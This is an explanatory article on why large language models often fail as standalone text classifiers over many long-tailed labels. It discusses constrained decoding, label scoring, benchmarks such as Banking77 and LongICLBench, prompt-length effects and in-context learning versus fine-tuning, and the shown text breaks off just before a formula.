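# Why large language models often fail as standalone classifiers over large, long-tailed label sets

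## How a language model is made to choose a label

Text classification means assigning a text one label from a fixed list, called the label set. A spam filter has two labels, a bank's help desk may have dozens, and a regulator that sorts accident reports may have more than a thousand. For a long time, the usual tool was a model trained on labelled examples of the specific task. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can be used without that training. The user describes the task in words, lists the labels and reads off the model's answer. This often works well with a handful of labels, but with a large label set it is often much less accurate than a small trained model. Many large label sets are also long-tailed, so a few head labels cover most of the texts while many tail labels hardly ever occur.

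*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, a dataset of 13,083 bank customer messages sorted into 77 "intents", the things a customer might want. "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" belongs under "failed top-up". If the money arrived and then disappeared, the label is "reverted top-up". A message from a customer who has found a lost card and asks whether it still works belongs under "link to existing card", even though it contains the words "lost card" and the label set also has an intent for lost cards. A wrong label that competes with the right one, as the lost-card intent does here, is a distractor, and it is a plausible distractor if a reader could mistake it for the right label.

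### Generating a label and scoring a label

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first learns to do this from a body of text called its pretraining corpus. Because the model can produce text other than the 77 labels, using it as a classifier requires a way to turn next-token probabilities into a choice among them.

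The simplest method is free generation, in which the prompt lists the labels, the model writes an unconstrained answer, and a program searches the output for a label. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used prompts that cast the model as a customer support analyst, listed the 77 intents and supplied a message such as "How do I locate my card?" Their program searched for the longest label first, so that "very positive" would not be mistaken for "positive", and counted an answer it could not parse as wrong. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, instead mapped each output to the nearest valid label, using a second model trained to measure how similar two sentences are.

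Constrained decoding lets the model produce only labels from the set. A program arranges the labels in a prefix tree, in which labels that begin with the same tokens share a branch, and at each step it blocks every token that does not continue a valid label. Cook and Song tested this on nine open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Mean accuracy was 72.4% with free generation and 72.3% with constrained decoding, so invalid answers explain very little of the error for models of this kind. The constraint harmed one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. On Banking77 it corrected 1.66% of the model's answers and made 11.59% wrong, probably because a model about to write a preamble such as "Answer:" must instead choose among label tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

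Label scoring needs no generation at all. A program appends each label to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, handled multiple-choice questions by comparing likelihoods in this manner. For a prompt $x$ and a label $y$ made up of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

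$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A label's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the label's preceding tokens. The label with the highest score is chosen. Banking77 labels average about 3.5 tokens in Llama 3.1, so most scores multiply several probabilities. Because each probability is below one, the raw product favours short labels.

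Scoring and constrained decoding can choose different labels. Suppose that after "How do I locate my card?" the model gives "card" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the label and "lost" a probability of 0.4. After "card", it gives "arrival" 0.6 and "delivery" 0.4, and "delivery" is almost certain to be followed by "estimate". After "lost", "card" is almost certain. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.30 for "card arrival", 0.20 for "card delivery estimate" and 0.40 for "lost card", so scoring picks "lost card". Constrained decoding that takes the most likely token at each step starts with "card" and ends at "card arrival". In Cook and Song's experiments, both procedures averaged 72.3%, so such cases were evidently rare or cancelled out.

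A cheaper variant replaces each label with a single symbol, usually a letter, and asks the model for the symbol. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, sets out the arithmetic. One pass through the model yields a raw score $v_k$ for the symbol of each of the $K$ labels, and the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(v_j)}$$

The softmax function turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. When the model answers with a letter that stands for a label, the length of the label's name no longer matters, but the model has to connect the message with a name and the name with a letter. Cook and Song report that using letters lowers accuracy by an average of 3 to 6 points.

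### The classification head

A trained classifier avoids spelling altogether. It ends in a classification head, an output layer with one score per label. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) writes the head as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of $D$ numbers by which the model's last layer represents the text, $A$ is a table of weights with $K$ rows and $D$ columns, and $b$ holds one further number per label. Each row of $A$ belongs to one label. Whether that label reads "card arrival" or "polycythemia vera", whether it takes two tokens or nine, and whether those tokens are common or rare makes no difference to its score. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, sets $A$ and $b$ and usually adjusts the rest of the model as well.

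In 2020, Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, in this way. It classified 93.7% of the Banking77 test messages correctly after training on the full data, and 83.4% after training on ten examples per intent. The drop points to a weakness of classification heads, which don't use label names and so must learn every label from examples. A tail label may have only one or two. Adding a label also requires more training. A language model that is given the label names can at least try to assign a label that has no examples.

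### Zero-shot use, demonstrations and the meaning of "standalone"

In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only instructions and label names. In-context learning adds demonstrations, each a text with its correct label, and the model learns the task from them without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues made this distinction standard with GPT-3, whose prompts held at most 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations in most of their tasks. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) shows a short Banking77 prompt with three demonstrations, one of which pairs "My physical card is not working" with the label "card not working". The prompt ends with a new message whose label is left blank.

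Three demonstrations leave 74 of the 77 intents without an example. In 2023, Milios and colleagues could fit about 110 short customer messages into a prompt, fewer than two per intent. They therefore used a retriever, a separate model that searches a pool of labelled examples for the ones most similar to the new message, and put only those examples in the prompt.

A standalone classifier is a language model with unchanged weights that picks the label without a separate retriever or trained classifier. It can still use fixed demonstrations, constrained decoding and label scoring, since none of these adds a second model that can predict the label. Milios and colleagues' system is not standalone because its retriever can predict labels without using a language model. With ten stored examples per intent, copying the label of the most similar example scored 85.4% on Banking77.

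In *A Simple and Effective Framework for Strict Zero-Shot Hierarchical Classification*, Bhambhoria, Chen and Zhu (2023) concluded that large language models "perform poorly as a standalone model for long-tail classification", an early use of "standalone" in this context. They rearranged Web of Science, a collection of scientific abstracts, so that a few fields had many abstracts and many fields had few. T0pp, a language model with 11 billion parameters, named the right field for 5.5% of the abstracts, while BART-MNLI, with 407 million parameters, did so for 48.1%. BART-MNLI had been trained on general sentence pairs to predict whether one statement follows from another. It was used to test each label by predicting whether the sentence "This text is related to [label]" followed from the abstract.

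An unknown part of the gap between T0pp and BART-MNLI has nothing to do with the long tail, because only BART-MNLI was restricted to valid labels. In the example prompts, T0pp is asked what area the text is related to but is not given the list of permitted fields, so it could give a sensible answer that was not in the label set.

### Three frequencies behind the phrase "long tail"

The phrase also needs some care, because writers use it for quantities that can move independently.

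Label frequency is how often a label occurs in the task's own data. Bhambhoria and colleagues built a second dataset from 3,000 Amazon reviews of beauty products, where 1,230 reviews are labeled "Face" and only one is labeled "Makeup Remover". Such counts strongly affect a classifier trained on the data. A zero-shot language model isn't trained on it, so a label's rarity in the dataset cannot by itself make the model less accurate. If the model does worse on tail labels, something else about those labels must be the reason.

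One candidate measure is concept frequency, which is how often the label's name, or the thing it names, occurs in the pretraining corpus. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "long tail" in this sense, to mean that most items of knowledge appear rarely in a model's training text. Counting is awkward because one thing can have several names, so *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which studies models trained on images and captions, includes synonyms of the class name in its count.

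Token frequency is how often the tokens in a label's name occur in the pretraining corpus. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it as occurrences per million tokens of The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. Many developers keep their corpora secret, and counting tokens takes a lot of computation even when the corpus is available, so Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a stand-in. The usual method of building a vocabulary merges the most common character sequences first, so a low number suggests a frequent token. The estimate is rough because developers often build the vocabulary from a different body of text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also points out that rare tokens tend to be longer and are more often capitalised. Either property could affect a model independently of rarity.

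The tail label "Makeup Remover" has an everyday name, while "Polymerase chain reaction", a technical term, is the most frequent label in the rearranged Web of Science data, with 95 abstracts. "Polycythemia Vera", a blood disorder, has only one abstract there and is surely uncommon in general text. Its tokens need not be rare, though, because a tokenizer usually splits an unusual word into shorter pieces that occur in many other words. Bhambhoria and colleagues offer the label as an example of tokens that may be infrequent in pretraining corpora, but they give no counts, and the description fits the name better than its tokens.

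### Accuracy, macro-F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. On a long-tailed label set, it mostly reflects performance on the most common labels. Macro-F1 is the usual way to correct for this. For each label, precision ($P$) is the share of texts given the label that should have it, and recall ($R$) is the share of texts that should have the label that were given it. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all labels, so a label with one text counts as much as a label with a thousand.

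Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts and 11 labels, with 900 texts under one head label and 10 under each of ten tail labels. Classifier A gives every text the head label. Classifier B labels 810 of the 900 head texts correctly and spreads the other 90 evenly over the tail labels. For each tail label, it gets 8 of the 10 texts right and gives the other two the head label.

| | Accuracy | F1, head label | F1, each tail label | Macro-F1 |
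|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90.0% | 94.7% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Classifier B | 89.0% | 93.6% | 59.3% | 62.4% |

By accuracy, A is slightly better, though it never labels a tail text correctly. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports a milder case in practice. Accuracy and F1 diverged on two of its datasets, and a manual check of the errors showed that the gap came from the minority classes. Macro-F1 is noisy when many labels have only one test text each, because a single answer can swing such a label's F1 between 0 and 100%.

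Both measures need a baseline. Random guessing among $K$ equally likely options is right $1/K$ of the time, which is 50% for two labels and 1.3% for 77. An accuracy of 40% is therefore worse than chance on a yes-or-no question but about thirty times chance on Banking77. When the labels are unbalanced, always choosing the most common one gives a higher baseline. Answering "Face" for all 3,000 beauty reviews would give an accuracy of 41.0%. BART-MNLI scored 34.4% on them, and the best of the combined systems that Bhambhoria and colleagues proposed reached 41.2%. However, always answering "Face" would give a macro-F1 below 6%, compared with 25.1% for BART-MNLI.

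### Four suspected causes

Bhambhoria and colleagues suspected that language models classify poorly because of rare label tokens, numerous distractors and long inputs. Label names may contain tokens that were rare in the pretraining corpus, which the model handles less reliably than common ones. A large label set may hold many plausible distractors, and the model has to choose the right label over all of them. A prompt with all the labels and enough demonstrations to explain them may be too long to fit in the context window, or too long for the model to use well. Work on specialised label sets adds another possible cause: the people who labelled the data may have followed rules that neither the label names nor the prompt convey. A careful reader with the same prompt would then go wrong too.

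## Six datasets with 28 to 174 classes and prompts up to 50,000 tokens

Prompt length is the easiest of these possible causes to test, because adding demonstrations makes a prompt longer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *LongICLBench*, using six datasets with 28 to 174 labels. Their prompts contain one to five demonstrations of every label and range from about 800 to about 50,000 tokens. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open-weight models, most with six or seven billion parameters. All 15 models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models have since overtaken them.

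Two of the tasks are plain text classification. The model labels the emotion in a Reddit comment in GoEmotions and the intent of a bank customer in Banking77. In TacRED, the model has to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, such as a person and their religion. DialogRE has the same task in scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, with several pairs to label at once. In Few-NERD, the model has to find the names in a passage and then sort them by type. In Discovery, the model sees two sentences without the discourse marker that linked them, such as "however" or "coincidentally", and has to choose the missing one from 174 markers.

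The table shows each model's score with one demonstration per label and then with five. Scores are percentages, using F1 for TacRED, Few-NERD and DialogRE, and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 28 | 800 to 4,000 | 36.5 → 32.0 | 19.0 → 9.4 | 58.9 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 2,000 to 14,000 | 73.5 → 84.4 | 28.8 → 70.4 | 94.4 |
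| TacRED | 41 | 4,000 to 18,000 | 74.4 → 84.2 | 72.6 → 82.3 | 76.8 |
| Few-NERD | 66 | 5,000 to 24,000 | 53.4 → 56.8 | 55.4 → 42.4 | 70.9 |
| DialogRE | 36 | 8,000 to 32,000 | 42.9 → 57.7 | 29.6 → 34.3 | 77.1 |
| Discovery | 174 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 14.0 → 2.8 | 87.4 (disputed below) |

On TacRED, both commercial models ended up scoring higher than the trained model. However, the trained-model scores are the best published results and don't come from Li and colleagues' own sample of test items, so small gaps mean little. On Discovery, GPT-4 Turbo stayed close to the 0.6% that random guessing would give. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of a gap in the models' ability to "process long, context-rich sequences".

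Li and colleagues gave every label the same number of demonstrations and spread the test items evenly over the labels. They describe 500 test items per dataset, but the release by TIGER-Lab, their research group, has only 118 for DialogRE. Balanced sampling removes the difference between head and tail labels, so the benchmark cannot show how well a model handles a long-tailed label set. Rare label tokens are also unlikely to explain failures on Discovery, since its labels are mostly ordinary English adverbs. The remaining possible explanations are long prompts, plausible distractors and unclear instructions.

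### The trained model's score on Discovery

The 87.4% in the last row is almost certainly a copying error. *LongICLBench* credits this score on Discovery to a model called MTL, but MTL dates from 2018, before Discovery existed. The same number appears in *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning* (Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Discovery to train models to predict discourse markers and so improve at other language tasks. There, 87.4 is MTL's average across nine of those other tasks. Li and colleagues kept the figure when they republished *LongICLBench* in a journal in 2025 as *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*.

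Models that did train on the markers score far lower. Sileo and colleagues reached 20.6% with 10,000 sentence pairs per marker and 22.2% with about twice as many. On a version without the easiest pairs, accuracy was 9.3%. A later version of RoBERTa-base, trained on Discovery, reached 30.93% on validation data, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Discourse marker prediction / discourse connective prediction pretrained model*. These figures come from different selections of test pairs, so they are only roughly comparable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14.0%, from a single demonstration per marker, is nearly half of what RoBERTa-base achieved after extensive training. The other models still failed, with scores near zero, but no model seems to have done well on this task.

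### Why a few examples of "usually" teach so little

Sileo and colleagues collected Discovery automatically. They searched web text for pairs of consecutive sentences in which the second began with a marker and a comma, then deleted the marker. In one pair, the first sentence recalls that a Louisiana cookbook caused a sensation in 1984, and the second describes a family cookbook as "just as good". The correct answer is "happily" because the writer used that word, but "fortunately" would read equally well.

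This limits how accurate a classifier can be. Suppose the markers came in groups of six, and all six words in a group were equally natural in the same places. A perfect reader would identify the right group every time but would then have to guess, for an accuracy of one in six, or 17%. Real markers are less interchangeable, but Sileo and colleagues found that their classifier learned similar weights for "usually" and "normally", so a text that scores highly for one tends to score highly for the other. They also trained a model on only ten frequent markers, including "moreover", "additionally" and "furthermore", with 174,000 examples of each. Its accuracy reached just 51.9%.

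Any difference between such words is a matter of tendency. Writers may use "normally" slightly more often in some kinds of sentence, and a model can learn that preference from thousands of examples but hardly from five. Such word statistics help considerably on Discovery. A simple classifier that Sileo and colleagues ran, which only averages the representations of the words in each sentence, picked the right marker 21.9% of the time from a slightly longer list of candidates.

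Near-synonyms therefore explain why scores on Discovery are low, but not why most are almost zero. These words all appear many times in pretraining data, so a language model should at least be able to tell a contrast from a consequence, which would lift its score well above chance.

### Answers outside the label set

The prompts in *LongICLBench* do not list the labels. The model is told that its answer "must come from the demonstration examples", so it has to gather the permitted answers from those examples. The Discovery prompt also asks for a "conjunction word", although many of the markers are adverbs, and a model that follows the wording might well answer "and" or "but". Li and colleagues do not report how often an answer fell outside the label set, but we can estimate it from the scores of the open-weight models.

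On GoEmotions, seven of the 11 open-weight models scored zero with an 800-token prompt. The test items are spread evenly over 28 labels, so a model that picked labels at random, or answered "joy" every time, would get about 18 of 500 right. A score of zero means that the model hardly ever produced a valid label, or that the scoring program failed to recognise the ones it produced. LLaMA-2-7B-32K was one of the seven, yet it scored 77.2% on Banking77 with a 14,000-token prompt. Gemma-7B scored zero on Banking77 at every prompt length but reached an F1 of 44.0% on Few-NERD, where even the shortest prompt has 5,000 tokens.

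The same pattern appears on Discovery, where the open-weight models scored zero in 50 of their 52 completed runs. Random guessing among valid markers would get about three of 500 answers right, and would score zero in only about 6% of runs. The zeros are evidently due to a problem with the output, so they are almost no evidence about whether the models could tell the markers apart.

GPT-4 Turbo's results are harder to interpret because scores between 0.5% and 1.5% could come from random guessing among valid markers or from many invalid answers and a few correct ones. The test probably had fewer than 500 items, since 0.5% of 500 would be two and a half correct answers. If GPT-4 Turbo answered 200 items, the drop from 1.5% to 0.5% means that it got one answer right instead of three.

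Output format may also have lowered some of the better scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Banking77 rose from 28.8% with one demonstration per intent to 79.4% with two. The second demonstration may have taught it what an answer should look like, since it can hardly have taught it that much about banking. For comparison, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports 41.5% on Banking77 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, without any demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* provides more direct evidence. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B sorted requests into 151 intents without constrained decoding, both produced fewer invalid labels as the number of demonstrations grew, even after their accuracy had levelled off.

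Cook and Song found that invalid answers hardly matter, which is consistent with this because their prompts list the labels and their models are newer. Some later work on demonstrations also takes the precaution of listing the labels. For example, the Banking77 prompt in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gives all the categories before the first demonstration.

### Whether long prompts caused the failures

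The datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of prompt length or the number of labels. Li and colleagues present a chart in which scores fall from the datasets with short prompts to those with long ones, but it covers only Banking77, TacRED, DialogRE and Discovery. GoEmotions has the shortest prompts and the fewest labels, yet with five demonstrations per label, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.0% there, against 57.7% on DialogRE with a prompt eight times as long. The number of labels predicts difficulty no better than prompt length does, since Banking77 has more than twice as many labels as DialogRE and was much easier.

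Comparisons within a dataset are also flawed because longer prompts in *LongICLBench* always contain more demonstrations, and the benefit of extra examples can offset any harm from length. GPT-4 Turbo did better with longer prompts on four datasets and worse only on GoEmotions, which has the shortest prompts, and Discovery, which has the longest. On Banking77, Claude 3 Opus fell from 60.0% to 26.0% as prompts grew, while LLaMA-2-7B-32K rose from 30.2% to 77.2% over the same range.

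In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues also tested Discovery and found accuracy near zero at every number of demonstrations, with a decline from five demonstrations in total to ten. At 61 tokens each, ten demonstrations take up about 600 tokens, so models fail on Discovery long before the prompt becomes long. Both studies found that more demonstrations help on Banking77, the one dataset they both examine in detail, and Bertsch and colleagues saw the gains continue far beyond five per intent.

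The objection is valid but limited, because ten demonstrations can show at most ten of the 174 markers. A model that uses only the markers it has seen cannot score above 5.7%. Near-zero accuracy with a very short prompt is therefore expected, and it leaves open whether length reduces accuracy further once the prompt shows every marker. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was accurate enough for a drop to be visible. It got 70 of 500 items right with one demonstration per marker and 14 with five. The extra demonstrations were all correct and should have helped, so something about the longer prompt must have hurt. The cause could have been the 40,000 additional tokens or the 696 additional demonstrations, nearly all of which show a marker that is wrong for any given test item.

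### The order of the demonstrations

Li and colleagues also reordered a prompt without changing its content or length. They used the TacRED prompt with three demonstrations of each of the 41 relations, 123 in all. Demonstrations of the same relation had been scattered through the prompt, and the new version placed them next to each other.

Grouping the demonstrations lowered GPT-4 Turbo's F1 from 79.5% to 59.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 79.6% to 57.3%. Mistral-7B fell from 51.6% to 5.1%, while ChatGLM3-6B lost only 3.3 points. Since each pair of prompts contained the same 123 demonstrations, neither length nor missing information can explain the losses.

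Mistral-7B could handle only the relations whose demonstrations came at the end of the grouped prompt. This is recency bias, a tendency to favour what the model read last. Scattering the demonstrations hides the bias because every relation then has a fair chance of appearing late. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models* (2024), which tested 14 models on in-context learning in long prompts, also identified recency bias as one reason for failure. In the journal version of their study, Li and colleagues suggest that grouping may strengthen such position biases in general. That explanation fits GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro less well, because they found that these models' drops in performance did not depend on a relation's position in the prompt.

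Bertsch and colleagues offer an alternative explanation. A language model interprets each demonstration in the light of those before it, so neighbours with different labels can help it learn what distinguishes those labels. Sorting the demonstrations by label removes most of these nearby contrasts. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 demonstrations of 151 intents, a Llama 2 model's accuracy fell by 25.7 points, but sorting made very little difference with few demonstrations. They infer that contrasts between demonstrations affect the model only over short distances. If so, the loss is partly due to prompt length, since sorting a longer prompt puts contrasting examples further apart. The main results in *LongICLBench* all come from scattered demonstrations, so this penalty does not affect them.

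### Tests that vary length alone

To measure the effect of length by itself, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant essays between the facts of a problem and the question. They also checked whether the model could still recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Across five models and several kinds of task, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85%.

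Replacing the essays with blank space gave more mixed results. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy on four-option questions fell by 1.0 point for GPT-4o, 3.9 points for a Gemini model and 67.6 points for Claude 3.5, which ended at 14.6%. Guessing would have given 25%, so Claude probably failed to pick any of the options in many cases. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model given 25,000 blanks answered that there was too little information to work out a simple sum, which would count as an invalid label from a standalone classifier.

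The number of items in a prompt seems to matter more than its length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that success rates fall as a prompt asks a model to process more items at once. Adding sentences such as "The grass is green" to each item more than doubled the prompt's length, but success rates at any given number of items stayed about the same.

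This complicates the results of Esmi, Shahbahrami and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance*. They gave GPT-5, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 up to 20,000 social media posts in one prompt and asked them to list, by number, the posts that suggested depression. Accuracy fell beyond 5,000 posts, or about 70,000 tokens, and was between 50% and 53% at 20,000 posts. The two classes were equal in size, so an empty list would have scored 50%. GPT-5's precision remained at about 95%, so at that accuracy it listed at most about 6% of the posts it should have found. It seems to have skipped most of these posts rather than misjudged them. A classifier that labels one text per prompt doesn't have this problem.

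*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives the best explanation so far of why some long prompts do harm and others don't. A language model's attention weights over the earlier tokens in its prompt add up to one, so when some tokens get more attention, others get less. In the experiments, five open-weight models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to look up a value in prompts of 512 to 32,000 tokens. Some prompts were padded with neutral text and others with statements in the same format as the one that held the answer. With neutral padding, four of the five models stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so up to 32,000.

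The analysis covers 126,473 trials and uses $a^*$, the share of attention that falls on the statement with the answer. $\log(1/a^*)$, which rises as that share shrinks, explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how low a probability the model assigned to the right answer. The logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2% to 8%. These are very small models, and looking up a value is much simpler than choosing a discourse marker. But demonstrations in a prompt also compete for attention, because they all have the same format and most carry a label that is wrong for the new input. On this account, Gemini 1.5 Pro's decline on Discovery is due more to the 696 added demonstrations than to the length they added.

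Length alone can still do harm. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that as few as ten tokens of meaningless pseudo-words can change a model's answers to individual questions, and that adding more generally increases the effect. Average accuracy can hide this when some answers improve and others get worse. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also reason less when the prompt is longer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer prompts shortened it by 50%. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems also dropped, mainly on those of medium and high difficulty. If the same holds for classification, a long prompt would mainly hurt accuracy on choices between very similar labels.

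## Sorting customer requests into 77 to 151 intents with thousands of examples

For customer requests, unlike discourse markers, a prompt of nearly 50,000 tokens can make a model far more accurate than a short prompt can. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* measured this effect on five datasets. Two of them sort the same questions by the kind of answer they call for, one into 6 types and the other into 50. NLU sorts requests to a digital assistant into 68 intents. The other two are Banking77 and Clinic-150. Clinic-150 has 150 intents, from "improve credit score" to "meal suggestion", and one more label for requests that fit none of them.

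The five main models have about 7 billion parameters each and date from 2023 and 2024. Three are versions of Llama 2 that differ in how long a prompt they can take. Each prompt contained up to about 2,000 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, with no instructions or list of labels. Constrained decoding kept every answer inside the label set. For comparison, Bertsch and colleagues also chose demonstrations with BM25, a search formula that here ranks training examples by the words they share with the test message, but a model that depends on BM25 is no longer a standalone classifier.

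The table gives each model's best accuracy in percent.

| Model | Longest prompt (tokens) | Banking77, random | Banking77, BM25 | Clinic-150, random | Clinic-150, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4,000 | 56.4 | 93.2 | 60.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 2, extended | 32,000 | 82.4 | 94.3 | 84.4 | 89.8 |
| Llama 2, extended | 80,000 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 93.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
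| Qwen 2.5 7B | 128,000 | 88.6 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 |

Each figure is based on 250 test messages, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 had a much larger effect, raising the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets.

Much of the early gain probably comes from covering more intents. The original Llama 2 could fit at most 145 Clinic-150 demonstrations in its prompt. If all intents were equally common, a random draw of that size would miss about 38% of them, and a model that could only repeat labels from its prompt would score at most about 62%. Llama 2 scored 60.9%. On Banking77, 100 demonstrations cover about 73% of the intents, and Llama 2 scored 56.4%. The two Clinic-150 figures are so close partly by luck, because constrained decoding also let the model choose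 labels that no demonstration showed.

Bertsch and colleagues tested the role of the label set more directly by deleting a random half of the labels and measuring how many demonstrations a model needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy. For the 80,000-token Llama 2, the share of the prompt's maximum number of demonstrations needed fell from 43% to 29% on Banking77 and from 50% to 23% on Clinic-150. It rose slightly on the 50-type question dataset, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

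### How far the gains continue

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 5,390 Banking77 demonstrations, which fill 128,000 tokens. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct levelled off at 50 to 70 demonstrations per intent, with 80.8% at 50 and 82.3% at 70. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did better with shorter prompts, but its accuracy dropped at the longest one.

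Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, saw similar drops in some models. They averaged scores over Banking77, Clinic-150, two other classification datasets and a task of naming geometric shapes. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 78.5% at 64,000 tokens to 65.6% at 128,000, while Qwen2 72B stayed at 77.5%. They suspect that Llama's later training included too few very long texts. If so, the ceiling would be a limit of particular models rather than of in-context learning itself.

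On GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments sorted by emotion, Zou and colleagues found no steady gain from extra demonstrations for any model, which they attribute to the subjectivity of the labels. If annotators disagree about which comments show annoyance and which show disapproval, additional examples will contain the same disagreement. Tasks with only two labels may need just a few demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which applies in-context learning to detecting illicit promotion, reports that most of the benefit on two-label tasks came from the first 16 to 32 demonstrations, whereas accuracy on tasks with more labels was still rising at the largest number of demonstrations tested.

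### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Anyone with 2,000 labelled messages could also use them to train a classifier. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a classification head, both by adjusting all its weights and by LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. They initialized each label's row in the head with the language model's output weights for the first token of the label's name. This gave the head some information about what the labels meant, which helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many. They also kept whichever version of the model scored best on the test messages, which inflates the fine-tuning results.

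In-context learning generally beat LoRA when examples were scarce. On Clinic-150, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning ever beat it with an equal number of examples. A new classification head has to learn 151 labels, and 1,000 examples give it an average of fewer than seven per label. But on most of the datasets, full fine-tuning eventually did better than in-context learning because it could use many more examples than fit in a prompt.

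With 750 random demonstrations, the 80,000-token Llama 2 had reached at least 83.7% on Banking77, about the same as BERT-large in 2020 after training on ten examples per intent. None of the five larger models, using random demonstrations, matched the 93.7% that BERT-large reached after training on the full training set. BERT-large also needs less computation per message, since it doesn't have to process tens of thousands of tokens of examples. A developer can process a fixed set of demonstrations once and store the result, but the larger model must still attend to all of it for every new message.

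### Learning which answers are allowed

Demonstrations help partly by showing the model which labels are permitted. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations and no constrained decoding, and they attribute at least part of the models' early gains to this effect. This effect cannot explain the gains of the 7-billion-parameter models, which could produce only valid labels from the start.

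Models that have not learned to follow instructions, or that follow them badly, can give invalid labels very often. Upasani and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to continue text. It scored 33.9% on Banking77 with 3,850 demonstrations, 47 points below the instruction-tuned version. The base Llama 2 models did far better with fewer demonstrations when their output was restricted to valid labels, so answer format may account for much of the gap. In *Seeing the Unseen*, a Gemma model failed to give a permitted label in up to 58.94% of cases.

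Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Demonstrations in In-Context Learning for LLMs with Large Label Space* that strong models such as GPT-4 may need no examples when they are given descriptive label names. They add that datasets with extremely large label sets can still benefit from demonstrations written by people, while automatically generated ones may add nothing. This fits the idea that a strong model can infer nearly everything from a name like "improve credit score", and that a demonstration helps only when annotators use a label differently from what its name suggests.

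### Copying the label of a similar message

For the gains that remain once every answer is valid, Bertsch and colleagues propose a simple mechanism, which they call retrieval in context. As the model reads the prompt, it forms an internal representation of each demonstration. When it reaches the new message, its attention favours demonstrations that resemble the message, and the labels of those demonstrations become more probable as the answer. In simplified form, the score of a label $y$ is

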